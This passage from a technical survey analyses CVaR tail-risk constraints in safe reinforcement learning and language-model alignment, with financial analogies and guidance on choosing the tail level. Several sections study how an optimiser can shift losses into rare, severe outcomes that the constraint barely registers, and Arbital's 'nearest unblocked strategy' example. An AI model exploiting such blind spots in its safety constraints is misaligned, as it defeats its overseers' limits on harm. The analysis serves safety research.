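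The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fine-tunes the language model on example responses, then trains a reward model on human comparisons, and finally adjusts the language model to earn more reward without moving too far from its starting version. Safe RLHF adds a separate cost model and limits the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does the same, and chooses among several sampled responses.

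The cost model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that raters judge response y more harmful than response z is

> σ(c(x, y) − c(x, z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

and c(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x. Only differences between costs matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and costs can be negative. The bounds that assume non-negative costs therefore don't apply. Under a limit on the mean, very safe responses can also offset harmful ones. If 95% of responses cost −15 and 5% cost 85, the average is −10, but the CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is 35.

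### Training on the worst responses in each batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) presents RA-RLHF, an early application of CVaR to language models. The method adapts the gradually changing tail level used by Greenberg and colleagues. It optimises CVaR without a cost limit or a multiplier to enforce one, so training can end with tail losses that an operator would reject.

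In each iteration, the model completes 128 prompts, an existing classifier scores the completions, and the algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring ones for a PPO update. It keeps all 128 for the first 30 iterations, then steadily reduces the number until 95% of the way through training, when it keeps only a fraction alpha. Alpha was 0.4 for movie reviews and 0.2 for Wikipedia comments, which leaves 52 and 26 completions. Training on movie reviews took 194 iterations, and only about the last ten kept as few as 52 completions.

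The update also only approximates the CVaR gradient, which would make every response beyond the quantile less likely. PPO instead compares each response's reward with a learned prediction and normalizes the differences to average zero, so it makes the better of the selected bad responses more likely.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on three tasks, mainly with GPT-2 (117 million parameters). In one, the model had to complete a movie review positively. In the other two, it had to continue a Wikipedia comment or a piece of web text without toxicity. The table gives the average score on the most negative or toxic *prompts*, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

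| Task | Fine-tuning on examples only | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RA-RLHF did better on all three tasks, though for movie reviews the difference is only about two standard errors. In a single run on movie reviews with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the score on hard prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

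The average over all prompts improved too, from 1.01 to 1.24 with GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text. This is surprising, because RLHF trains for the average directly. The RLHF model may still have been improving when training stopped, or RA-RLHF may have moved further from the starting model. RA-RLHF had slightly higher perplexity, meaning that it predicted a fixed set of good texts less well, which fits the second explanation.

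These figures are averages over responses to hard prompts, not CVaRs. If a model handled such prompts well 99 times out of 100 and terribly once, the terrible response would barely change the average. The figures also leave out bad responses to mild prompts.

### The tail over prompts and the tail for each prompt

RA-RLHF ranks responses to different prompts together, so hard prompts can fill most of its tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the CVaR over possible responses to each prompt and average it over prompts. (They describe RA-RLHF as doing the same, but its algorithm draws one response per prompt and sorts the whole batch.)

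Averaging over prompts understates harm concentrated in a few of them, and those may be the prompts a malicious user looks for. Averaging over a robot's starting layouts can similarly hide a few dangerous ones.

Liu and colleagues mainly aim to let a user choose the tail level, alpha, after training. Their model takes alpha as an input, and they sample many values of it during training. A second network predicts the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold for each prompt and alpha, so the algorithm doesn't need to sort responses to find it. They report that this single model comes close to models trained separately for each tail level. Like RA-RLHF, their method optimises CVaR without setting a limit on it.

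*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, applying a nested risk measure at each step of generation.

### A constraint relative to an earlier model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do impose a constraint. Their method, RAD, compares the trained model's cost distribution with that of a reference model, the version before reinforcement learning. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. RAD relaxes this to

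> ∫ w(u)·(F⁻¹_ref(u) − F⁻¹(u))⁺ du ≥ κ,

where F⁻¹(u) is the trained model's cost at quantile u, F⁻¹_ref(u) is the reference model's, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w set which quantiles count. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives the CVaR version at alpha = 0.1.

The superscript plus means that the constraint counts only quantiles that improved. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 20 throughout its worst tenth, while the trained model has a cost of 0 in the better half of that tenth and 60 in the worse half. The improvement is 20 over half the tail, or 10 on average, so the trained model meets the constraint with κ = 10. But its CVaR has risen from 20 to 30, and it would still meet the constraint if the 60 were 6,000. Chittepu and colleagues' proof that CVaR falls by at least κ assumes that no quantile in the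 tail gets worse, which they expect to hold approximately near the end of training.

RAD's training update gives little reason to expect it to reduce the most extreme costs. It gives a response a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed, but without smoothing, only quantiles that already beat the reference count. A response whose cost is above all of those quantiles gets no bonus, whether the cost is 60 or 6,000. RAD smooths the constraint to make it differentiable, which may soften this effect.

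Despite the loophole, the experiments showed an improvement. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harm. They used κ = 10 and gave Safe RLHF an average-cost limit of −10, since the reference model's average cost was about 0. The table shows the share of responses the cost model judged safe and the results of direct comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. In those comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful. All figures are averages of three runs.

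| Model | Safe responses | Win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR at 0.1 | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially with the quantile | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The CVaR version had a lower CVaR than both the reference model and Safe RLHF. Compared with Safe RLHF, though, it had a higher average cost and won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Its lead of four percentage points on HarmBench is well within the variation between runs. The version with exponential weights, an example of a spectral risk measure, had a clearer lead.

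RAD and Safe RLHF also use different training algorithms, so the version of RAD with equal weights is a useful control. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that the extra weight on the tail accounts for RAD's gains. But the cost model used to count safe responses also guided training, and the HarmBench judge compares pairs of responses without measuring how harmful either one is.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies a chance constraint to fine-tuning, which leaves the size of the worst costs unlimited.

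### Filtering with a calibrated threshold

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and reject bad responses. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, choose the rejection threshold so that the CVaR of *human* harm ratings stays below a limit d, although only a machine score is available in use. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample many responses to each calibration prompt, and collect a machine score and a human rating for each response.
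2. For each possible threshold, keep the responses with machine scores below it and record the worst human rating among them. If none remain, the rating is zero.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings over all prompts and add a margin of 1.645 standard errors, for 95% confidence.
4. Take the highest threshold at which this upper estimate is at most d, provided that it is also at most d at every lower threshold.

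In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the threshold. Lower limits need more samples, or more refusals.

As the number of calibration prompts grows, the probability that the true CVaR is at most d approaches 95% or more. This guarantee requires bounded ratings and independent prompts from the same population the model will face in use. The machine score doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor score only leads to more rejected responses. Two alternative margins also hold for finite samples, but they are more cautious and require more computation.

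Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with 40 responses each from LLaMA 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. They tried tail levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 and limits from 0.15 to 0.35. All three kinds of margin kept the CVaR within the limit, and their main method needed the fewest samples. However, they used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and higher correlations required fewer samples.

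With ratings between 0 and 1, even the strictest combination, a CVaR limit of 0.15 at alpha = 0.1, allows the worst rating of 1 on up to 1.5% of prompts, or 15,000 in a million.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the prompts change. The reweighting argument for CVaR shows that the average rating is still at most 0.15 if harmful prompts become no more than ten times as common as they were in calibration. An attacker who finds one prompt that passes the filter can easily exceed that factor by sending it repeatedly.

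### When the harm score saturates

A score saturates when further increases in harm barely change it. Consider two models whose other responses are harmless and score zero.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful responses | 2% | 1% |
| True harm of each | 10 | 10,000 |
| Score of each | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CVaR of the score at alpha = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CVaR of true harm at alpha = 0.1 | 2 | 1,000 |

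A limit of 0.15 on the CVaR of the score rejects Model 1 and accepts Model 2, whose tail is 500 times worse. At alpha = 0.01, the CVaR of the score is 0.90 for Model 1 and 0.99 for Model 2. This ranks the models correctly, but they differ by only a tenth instead of a factor of a thousand, and no choice of alpha can recover differences that the score doesn't contain.

Training has the same problem. With a threshold of zero, the penalty for the severe response is only 10% larger than for the moderate one, so the update only slightly favors removing the severe one first. If more than a fraction alpha of responses are exactly at the ceiling, the penalty can vanish, as it does at the tail barrier Greenberg and colleagues described.

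Toxicity classifiers are prone to saturation because they learn to separate toxic text from non-toxic text rather than to grade its severity. The Wikipedia comments in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues had separate labels for severe toxicity, threats and identity hate, but the study used only the broad label "toxic". Its sentiment scores show that an extreme value can be a poor guide to how negative a text is. A movie review opening that calls the premise decent but the film bland scored −3.05, while one whose writer ranks the film among the worst of about a thousand scored −2.80. Roughly 1,800 of the 25,000 test openings scored below −2.8, and the lowest printed example scored −3.05. The scores seem to have a floor near that value, though a handful of examples can't establish one.

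Bradley–Terry costs have no fixed ceiling, but they compress severity in another way. Suppose 99% of raters judge an insult more harmful than a polite refusal, and 99% judge instructions for a weapon more harmful than the insult. Each step adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to the cost. If the refusal has a cost of 0, the insult has a cost of 4.6 and the weapon instructions 9.2, only twice as much. The gap between two costs depends on how consistently raters agree, and they may agree equally about small and enormous differences in harm. Training also does little to widen a gap that is already large, because the gradient at a gap of 5 is little more than 1% of its strength at a gap of zero. Chen and colleagues make the general point that such scores capture the order of preferences but not their size.

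In their own data, the retrained classifier gave most responses low scores, and its scores had a lighter tail than those of the original Detoxify. Calibration corrects for this because the limit applies to the second rating, not to the machine score. But human ratings can saturate as well. If the rating is the share of annotators who call a response toxic, it reaches its maximum once they all agree, whether the response is an insult or a death threat.

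To measure how much severity a score fails to capture, an operator needs an independent scale. For example, experts could grade the damage that the top-scoring responses might do. If responses with nearly equal scores received very different grades, the true tail would be longer than the measured one.

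## Can an optimiser move its losses to where the constraint does not register them?

An optimiser can move its losses in this way if severe, rare losses bring more reward than mild, frequent ones with the same CVaR. Economists have proved results of this kind for traders, whom markets pay to take on the risk of rare losses. A robot may have no such incentive, and the experiments on trained agents described below provide only indirect evidence.

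### Reward decides between A and B

Policy A loses 25 in one episode out of 20, and Policy B loses 1,250,000 in one out of a million. Both have a CVaR of 25 at alpha = 0.05. Suppose A earns an average reward of 10 and B earns 11. Both meet a limit of 25, so an optimiser that maximises reward within the limit selects B. A Lagrangian method also selects B, because its penalty depends on CVaR and is therefore equal for both policies at every value of λ. B would be selected even if its reward advantage were only 0.001, and the objective does not have to favour rare, large losses for this to happen.

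Suppose the designer now lowers alpha to 0.001, which rules out B. A policy that loses 25,000 with probability one in a million still meets the limit exactly, and if it earns 10.5, the optimiser selects it over A. The limit also still allows a loss of 1,250,000 if its probability is at most one in 50 million.

| Probability of the loss | Largest loss allowed at alpha = 0.05 | At alpha = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
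| One in a thousand | 1,250 | 25 |
| One in a million | 1,250,000 | 25,000 |
| One in a billion | 1.25 billion | 25 million |

Tightening alpha divides every entry by 50, which improves safety at any given probability. It does not set a maximum loss, because the table could continue downwards indefinitely.

### What makes severe losses pay

For a policy that has no cost in most episodes, the constraint in effect limits expected cost to αd, which is 1.25 at α = 0.05. The optimiser gets the most reward within this limit by taking the risks with the highest reward per unit of expected cost.

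The optimiser moves losses deeper into the tail only where the return gained per unit of expected loss rises with severity. Suppose a policy that takes no risks earns 9. Policy A then gains 1 for an expected loss of 1.25, a rate of 0.8, and policy B gains 2 for the same expected loss, a rate of 1.6. If B earned only 9.5, its rate would be 0.4 and the optimiser would choose A.

In many tasks, an optimiser does not move its losses to where the constraint misses them. A robot that drives through a hazard may arrive no sooner than one that goes round it. The large tails that Tetteh and Fleming measured in navigation often came with a poor return, which looks more like failed learning than a trade of safety for return. The incentive to make tail losses larger also ends at the highest possible cost, for example 1,000 in a benchmark that counts unsafe steps. In some environments, nothing the agent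 can do has a small chance of an enormous loss, so it has no such gamble to take.

An agent that learns from samples can choose B without making any such calculation. B's disaster hardly ever appears in a training batch, so its measured CVaR is almost always zero, while A's is about 25. With λ = 0.1, A scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and B would beat that even if it earned only 8. In this case the agent chooses B because the disaster is so rare in its data, not because it has learned to hide its losses.

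### Traders under a VaR limit

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) study an investor who maximises expected utility and must keep final wealth above a floor with probability at least 1 − α. They assume that utility is concave, meaning that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, so the investor dislikes risk. They also assume a complete market, in which the investor can buy or sell a payment in any future outcome at a known price. A payment costs most in the outcomes where the economy does worst.

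The best plan divides the outcomes into three groups. In good outcomes, the investor behaves much as if there were no limit. In moderately bad outcomes, the investor buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. In the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection because protection costs the most there. Protecting the middle group takes money from the other two, so the investor has less wealth in the worst outcomes than without a limit. The choice of unprotected outcomes depends only on α and market prices.

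Basak and Shapiro's charts use a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, alpha = 0.01 and logarithmic utility over one year. Under their formula, these values give wealth in the worst 1% of outcomes that is about 11% lower with the VaR limit than without it. In the mildest of these outcomes, an investor loses 60% of the starting wealth with the limit and 55% without it. In a related model of a whole market, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that VaR limits tend to reduce volatility but in some cases raise the probability of extreme losses.

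VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. Basak and Shapiro study a limit that accounts for it by capping the expected shortfall below the floor, with each loss weighted by the price of money in that outcome. Under this limit, the investor buys partial protection in the worst outcomes and has more wealth there than without a limit.

The price weights matter, though. Without them, Basak and Shapiro's formula implies that the investor again has less than with no limit in the outcomes where avoiding a loss costs most, although they write that their conclusions survive. This happens because the cost of avoiding a loss keeps rising as outcomes get worse, while a plain average gives every unit of loss the same weight. A CVaR limit leads to a formula of the same form in the tail, so it too can increase losses in the worst outcomes, even for a risk-averse investor. In this example, the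 unweighted limit has this effect only in outcomes with a total probability below one in 100,000.

### A CVaR limit that does not restrain

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, reach a much stronger conclusion for a different kind of trader, one who cares less and less about each further unit of loss. Psychologists have found such preferences in experiments, where utility plotted against gains and losses forms an S-shaped curve. Limited liability has a similar effect on a perfectly rational person, because a trader who bankrupts the bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, however much the bank loses.

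The proof uses a payoff with only two values, a modest gain k almost always and a huge loss with a tiny probability p. Suppose the CVaR of losses at alpha = 0.05 may be at most 25. The worst 5% of outcomes then contains the disaster and many ordinary gains, and the gains offset part of the loss. The largest loss allowed is

> ( αd + (α − p)·k ) / p.

If a CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes to 25, a loss with a probability of one in a million can be as large as 1,250,000 when costs can't be negative. If gains count as negative costs and the policy gains 10 in every other outcome, the loss can be as large as 1,749,990. A gain of 1,000 raises that limit to 51,249,000.

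The loss hardly affects the trader's expected utility. If utility is the square root of a gain and minus the square root of a loss, the gain of 10 adds about 3.16 and the disaster subtracts 0.0013. If the trader makes the disaster a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, it subtracts only 0.00004.

The trader must also be able to afford the payoff. Promising to pay out in the worst outcomes raises money to pay for gains in all the others. Armstrong and Brigo assume that the price of a payment, relative to its probability, rises without bound as outcomes get worse. This holds in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate. Under these assumptions, they prove that the trader can get as close as desired to the highest utility that would be possible without the CVaR limit.

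### A policy that only maximises reward

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which means that utility is linear in reward. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it needs a trader who discounts extreme losses. The same payoff still works when gains and losses form a single number. At alpha = 0.05 with a limit of 25, its expected value is

> 0.95·k − 1.25,

whatever the probability of the disaster. For a gain of 1,000 it is 948.75, and it has no upper bound. A trader with linear utility gets no direct benefit from making the loss rarer, but the market pays most per unit of expected loss in the worst outcomes, so that is where the trader sells.

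In *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2020) find the exact condition for a solution to exist when utility is linear and the market has one trading period. Maximising expected return under a CVaR limit has a solution only if asset prices are consistent with valuing a payment of 1 in each outcome at less than 1/α times that outcome's probability, after interest. CVaR multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most the same factor, 1/α. If the market pays more than this for a promise to cover a loss, each additional promise brings in more money than it adds to CVaR, so the trader can keep selling.

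In their example, returns are normal and the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio (expected return above the interest rate, divided by its standard deviation) of 2.5. The problem has no solution once alpha reaches about 0.016, which is below the 0.025 in the Basel III rules. The expected return is so high relative to its standard deviation that the worst 2.5% of outcomes still average a gain. The trader can therefore enlarge the position indefinitely without violating the limit, and this failure does not depend on rare disasters.

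Most safe reinforcement learning blocks this route by keeping cost non-negative and separate from reward. A good episode then can't offset a bad one, and a policy can't multiply its losses without also multiplying its CVaR. The weaker result about budgets does carry over from finance. The constraint still binds, but reward determines which losses fill the allowance. Because the Lagrangian penalty is linear above its threshold η, it gives the policy no incentive to prefer severe losses and no extra incentive to avoid them.

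A recorded cost can level off while the true harm keeps growing. If a crash ends the episode, the robot incurs no further cost, however much damage it did. Similarly, a toxicity score near its maximum can barely rise, however much more harmful a language model's output becomes. Like a trader with limited liability, the policy is then not penalised for the additional harm, so the same CVaR of recorded cost can go with ever larger damage.

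### Checking the limit throughout

The results so far apply only to a limit on the final outcome. Banks check a trader's risk at least daily, and Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, ask whether such repeated checks help against the same kind of trader. In their model, a risk manager computes at each moment the CVaR of the loss over a short period ahead, assuming the trader's position won't change.

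With a single stock in the Black–Scholes model, this limits the size of the position unless the stock's Sharpe ratio is too high. For a one-day period and alpha = 0.05, the annual ratio would have to exceed about 33, which is far above any realistic value. A trader who deals only in the stock needs very large positions at certain moments to produce a payoff with a rare, enormous loss. The limit rules out those positions and lowers the trader's best attainable utility.

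The protection may disappear if the trader can also buy and sell options. A digital option pays a fixed amount if the price ends beyond some level. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader can repeatedly replace a risky position in these options and satisfy the limit at every moment while utility rises without bound.

A similar distinction may determine which robot tasks benefit from a limit on the remaining cost. If a disaster takes many steps to develop, the limit can catch it on the way, as with the robot that has reached the ice. A single action with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe resembles an option, in that it passes the check when the agent takes it and any loss has already happened by the next step.

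### Trained hedging agents

Hedging experiments show how neural networks behave when they minimise CVaR in a setting where gains can offset losses. A bank that has sold an option can reduce its risk by holding some of the underlying stock. The textbook method, delta hedging, sets the number of shares based on how much the option's price moves when the stock's price moves. Deep hedging instead trains a network to choose the number of shares.

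In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on 400,000 simulated price paths from a market model fitted to the S&P 500. Each network adjusted its holding daily over 63 days to offset a call option sold for 3.16 on a stock priced at 100. It was trained to minimise the CVaR of the final hedging error at one tail level, without a separate limit. To isolate any speculation, they subtracted the delta hedge from the network's holdings and measured how the remaining position performed on 100,000 new paths.

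| Tail level in training | Average profit of the remaining position | Its CVaR at that tail level | Rank correlation of network's and delta hedge's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.37 | −1.31 | −0.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.37 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| 0.15 | −0.04 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | −0.37 | 2.12 | 0.97 |

At tail levels of 0.5 and above, the networks had practically stopped hedging and were betting on the stock. Their average profit hardly changes across these levels, so they were probably holding as much stock as the borrowing limit allowed. François and colleagues describe the resulting distributions as having "a very fat left tail". At a tail level of 0.8 or higher, the CVaR of the extra position is negative, so it counts as safer than holding nothing by the measure used in training. At 0.15 and below, the networks kept close to the delta hedge, which lowered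 risk but produced a small average loss.

*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also reports no speculation at a tail level of 0.05. The CVaR of the extra position was between 1.58 and 1.78, well above zero, at every trading-cost level tested.

A small alpha therefore prevented the obvious kind of exploitation, in which ordinary gains outweigh bad losses within the averaged fraction. Neither result shows whether losses moved to where that average does not register them. Both tests evaluate the extra position using the same CVaR as in training, so a position that exploited the weakness of CVaR at 0.05 could pass. A more direct test would train agents at several tail levels, offer them a gamble that pays more as its losses become rarer and larger, and measure the probability and size of those losses separately.

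### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a more general form of this problem in AI alignment. If programmers penalise a system's best option because it is undesirable, the next-best option may be the most similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. In the page's example, programmers ask an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all forcible drugging by machines, it considers paying humans to administer the drugs.

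Arbital gives three preconditions for this. The system must search for options that achieve a goal, so that the reasons for choosing one option also favour similar ones. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. The designers must also lack a complete specification of what they value, because otherwise they could forbid everything of low value.

Tightening alpha partly fits the pattern, because the optimiser can no longer choose B and finds a similar gamble just inside the new boundary. But the replacement has a fiftieth of B's expected cost, whereas cocaine is roughly as bad as heroin. The CVaR constraint applies to every policy's distribution of costs, so a policy can't escape it by reaching the same recorded loss in a new way. The third precondition matters more for harms that the cost function leaves out. If a designer counts collisions but not near misses,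 an optimiser may replace collisions with near misses, and no value of alpha would affect that substitution.

A commenter on the page doubts that anyone will build systems that maximise a goal minus an improvised penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". According to the reply, the disagreement is over whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options at all. Constrained reinforcement learning does maximise a stated reward within a stated limit, so the objection has less force here. The space of options is much richer for some systems than for others. For example, a trading system has many ways to cause a rare catastrophe, while a simulated robot on a flat plane has few.

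### When a cap on expected loss is enough

A defender of CVaR can reply that the optimiser gains very little by moving losses deeper into the tail. If costs are never negative, the probability of a loss times its size cannot exceed αd, however the optimiser trades one against the other.

That is enough for an operator who can pay for every loss. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete 100 episodes a day runs 100,000 episodes daily. Under Policy B, it would lose 1,250,000 about once every ten days, which averages 125,000 a day, the same as under Policy A. If B earns more, a company with enough reserves has good reason to choose it.

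This reply is not enough if one such loss would bankrupt the company or kill someone. It also assumes that the estimated probabilities are right and that recorded cost is proportional to harm. When gains can offset losses, the cap on probability times size no longer holds. In the trader's payoff with a gain of 1,000, that product is about 51 for the disaster, although the CVaR is still 25 at alpha = 0.05.

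Losses that occur together weaken the reply further. Suppose B's disaster has a common trigger, such as a fault in a shared map, that affects all 1,000 robots in the same episode. The probability for each robot is still one in a million, and the expected total is unchanged. But when the trigger occurs, the fleet loses 1.25 billion at once, and a CVaR computed from one robot's episodes does not change.

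## How should the tail level alpha be chosen?

A designer should choose alpha together with the cost limit d, because the bound on large losses depends on their product. The designer starts with a loss the operator wants to avoid and the highest probability of that loss the operator would accept. For rare and severe losses, the resulting alpha is usually far below the levels used in published experiments and may be impractical for training.

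### From a tolerated loss to alpha

With non-negative costs, a CVaR constraint limits the probability of a cost of L or more to αd/L, for any L above d. This probability stays at or below q if

> α·d ≤ q·L.

Suppose the operator accepts a loss of 10,000 or more in at most one episode in a million. Then q·L is 0.01. With d = 25, alpha can be at most 0.01/25 = 0.0004, so about one episode in 2,500 falls in the tail.

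Most operators worry about more than one size of loss. Each size has its own q·L, and alpha has to be low enough for the smallest one. If a loss of 1,000,000 is acceptable only once in a billion episodes, q·L is 0.001 and alpha drops to 0.00004.

Other pairs of alpha and d give the same protection against the large loss. An alpha of 0.05 with a limit of 0.2 also has a product of 0.01, but it allows much less routine cost. If cost counts unsafe steps, at most one episode in 100 can contain an unsafe step. With alpha at 0.0004 and d at 25, a robot could spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode. A designer can therefore set d to allow the routine cost the task requires, then lower alpha until the product is small enough.

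The rule covers the worst shape of tail, so a designer who can justify a milder assumption can use a larger alpha. If costs follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.2 and d is 25, an alpha of 0.011 keeps the probability of a loss above 10,000 below one in a million. With index 2, an alpha of 0.64 is enough. But the index describes losses that the designer has hardly ever observed, so choosing alpha this way mostly replaces one uncertain number with another.

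### Exposure over many episodes

With alpha at 0.05 and d at 25, the probability of a loss of 10,000 or more can be as high as 0.000125. This is small for one episode, but the expected number of such losses grows with the number of episodes. The table gives the highest average number of these losses that each constraint permits and, for independent episodes, the chance of at least one.

| Episodes | alpha = 0.05: number | Chance of at least one | alpha = 0.0004: number | Chance of at least one |
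|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 12% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 71% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 125 | almost 100% | 1 | 63% |

An operator who cares about the whole period of use should therefore start from the total number of episodes, N. Setting q = r/N keeps the chance of any such loss below r, whether or not the episodes are independent. For a 1% chance over a million episodes, q is one in 100 million. With d = 25, alpha must then be at most 0.000004, or one episode in 250,000. A fleet that runs 100,000 episodes a day reaches a million in ten days, so an alpha that suits a small trial may be much too large for the fleet.

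### What a small alpha costs

Lowering alpha usually lowers return, as it did in the first tests of WCSAC. It also leaves fewer tail episodes to learn from. At alpha = 0.0004, a designer would need about 250,000 episodes to collect 100 from the tail.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, measured how much performance fell at several tail levels. They maximised the CVaR of return, without a separate cost limit, to train a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. They then made the traffic faster or denser than in training and ran 100 trials in each of six conditions. The table gives the range of merging results across those conditions.

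| Alpha | Collisions | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.1 | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 1.0 | 8–18% | 76–92% |

Lowering alpha from 1.0 to 0.6 removed most collisions with little loss of performance. Below 0.6 the car completed far fewer merges, and any further gain in safety was too small to measure in 100 trials. Tang and colleagues' claim that their risk-averse policies kept a high success rate holds for the left turn, where the car succeeded in every trial at 0.3 and below, but not for merging at small alpha. The car was cautious because of the reward. A collision scored −50, running out of time scored 0 and finishing scored more than 10, so a car that never merged avoided the worst outcome completely. An earlier attempt to get safer policies by raising the collision penalty to 1,000 had a similar effect, and the car often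 didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

A smaller alpha doesn't always reduce success. When Tang and colleagues moved the trained policy to CARLA, another driving simulator, the car completed every left turn at alpha = 0.2 but crashed in 42% of trials at alpha = 1.

If alpha is too small for a given limit d, no useful policy can meet the constraint. Suppose that any robot doing a certain job has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs 1,000. The accident adds at least 1 to the average cost, so αd must be at least 1. With d = 25, no policy that does the job can meet the constraint at an alpha below 0.04, and enforcing the constraint will produce a policy that doesn't do the job. In general, if a loss L has an unavoidable probability p, a useful policy needs αd ≥ pL. If q is the highest probability of that loss the operator will accept, the operator's tolerance requires αd ≤ qL.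 Both can hold only if p is no larger than q. Otherwise the designer has to change the task or the equipment, or the operator has to accept more risk.

Designers face the same difficulty when they set d. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which an agent crosses a square with a puddle in the middle and occasionally moves at random. The paper sets the limit at an average of eight steps in the puddle because a much lower limit would have made the goal hard to reach.

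### Levels in published experiments

Researchers have mostly trained and tested at much larger tail levels than the rule requires for rare disasters. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with WCSAC at alpha = 0.9, which they call almost risk-neutral. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) compared theirs with WCSAC at 0.5 in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*. The table lists these choices with others from earlier sections.

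| Study | Alpha | d | alpha × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, StaticEnv | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Hoang and colleagues, Safety Gym | 0.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Yang and colleagues, PointGoal and CarButton | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Keswani and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| McCarthy and colleagues, PointGoal1 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Tetteh and Fleming, final test | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, StaticEnv | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
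| McCarthy and colleagues, building energy | 0.05 | 720 | 36 |

The building test has the smallest alpha and the largest product, but its cost measures temperature, which isn't comparable with unsafe steps. Greenberg and colleagues used an alpha as low as 0.01 in their driving task, but they maximised CVaR and set no limit on it.

With an alpha of 0.9, CVaR averages the cost of all but the best tenth of episodes. If costs are never negative, this average exceeds the mean by at most 11%, so a low CVaR at that level is little evidence about the policy's tail. With an alpha of 0.5, CVaR can be at most twice the mean.

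Few of the studies explain their choice of alpha. Jiang and colleagues say WCSAC performed best at 0.9 in both reward and cost, but in Yang and colleagues' own StaticEnv results, the version trained at 0.9 had the highest cost of the three. Choosing alpha by performance in this way favours levels at which the constraint has little effect.

Papers also differ in what they call a CVaR constraint. Jiang and colleagues limit the average amount by which cost exceeds d, which has no tail level. Hoang and colleagues apply the normal-distribution formula to single episodes. They label an episode as good only if its reward is high enough and its cost plus 0.8 standard deviations is at most 18. The policy then learns to imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones. With a standard deviation of 10, a good episode can have a cost of at most 10. This gives a safety margin but doesn't limit the average cost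 over the worst half of episodes.

### How bank regulators chose theirs

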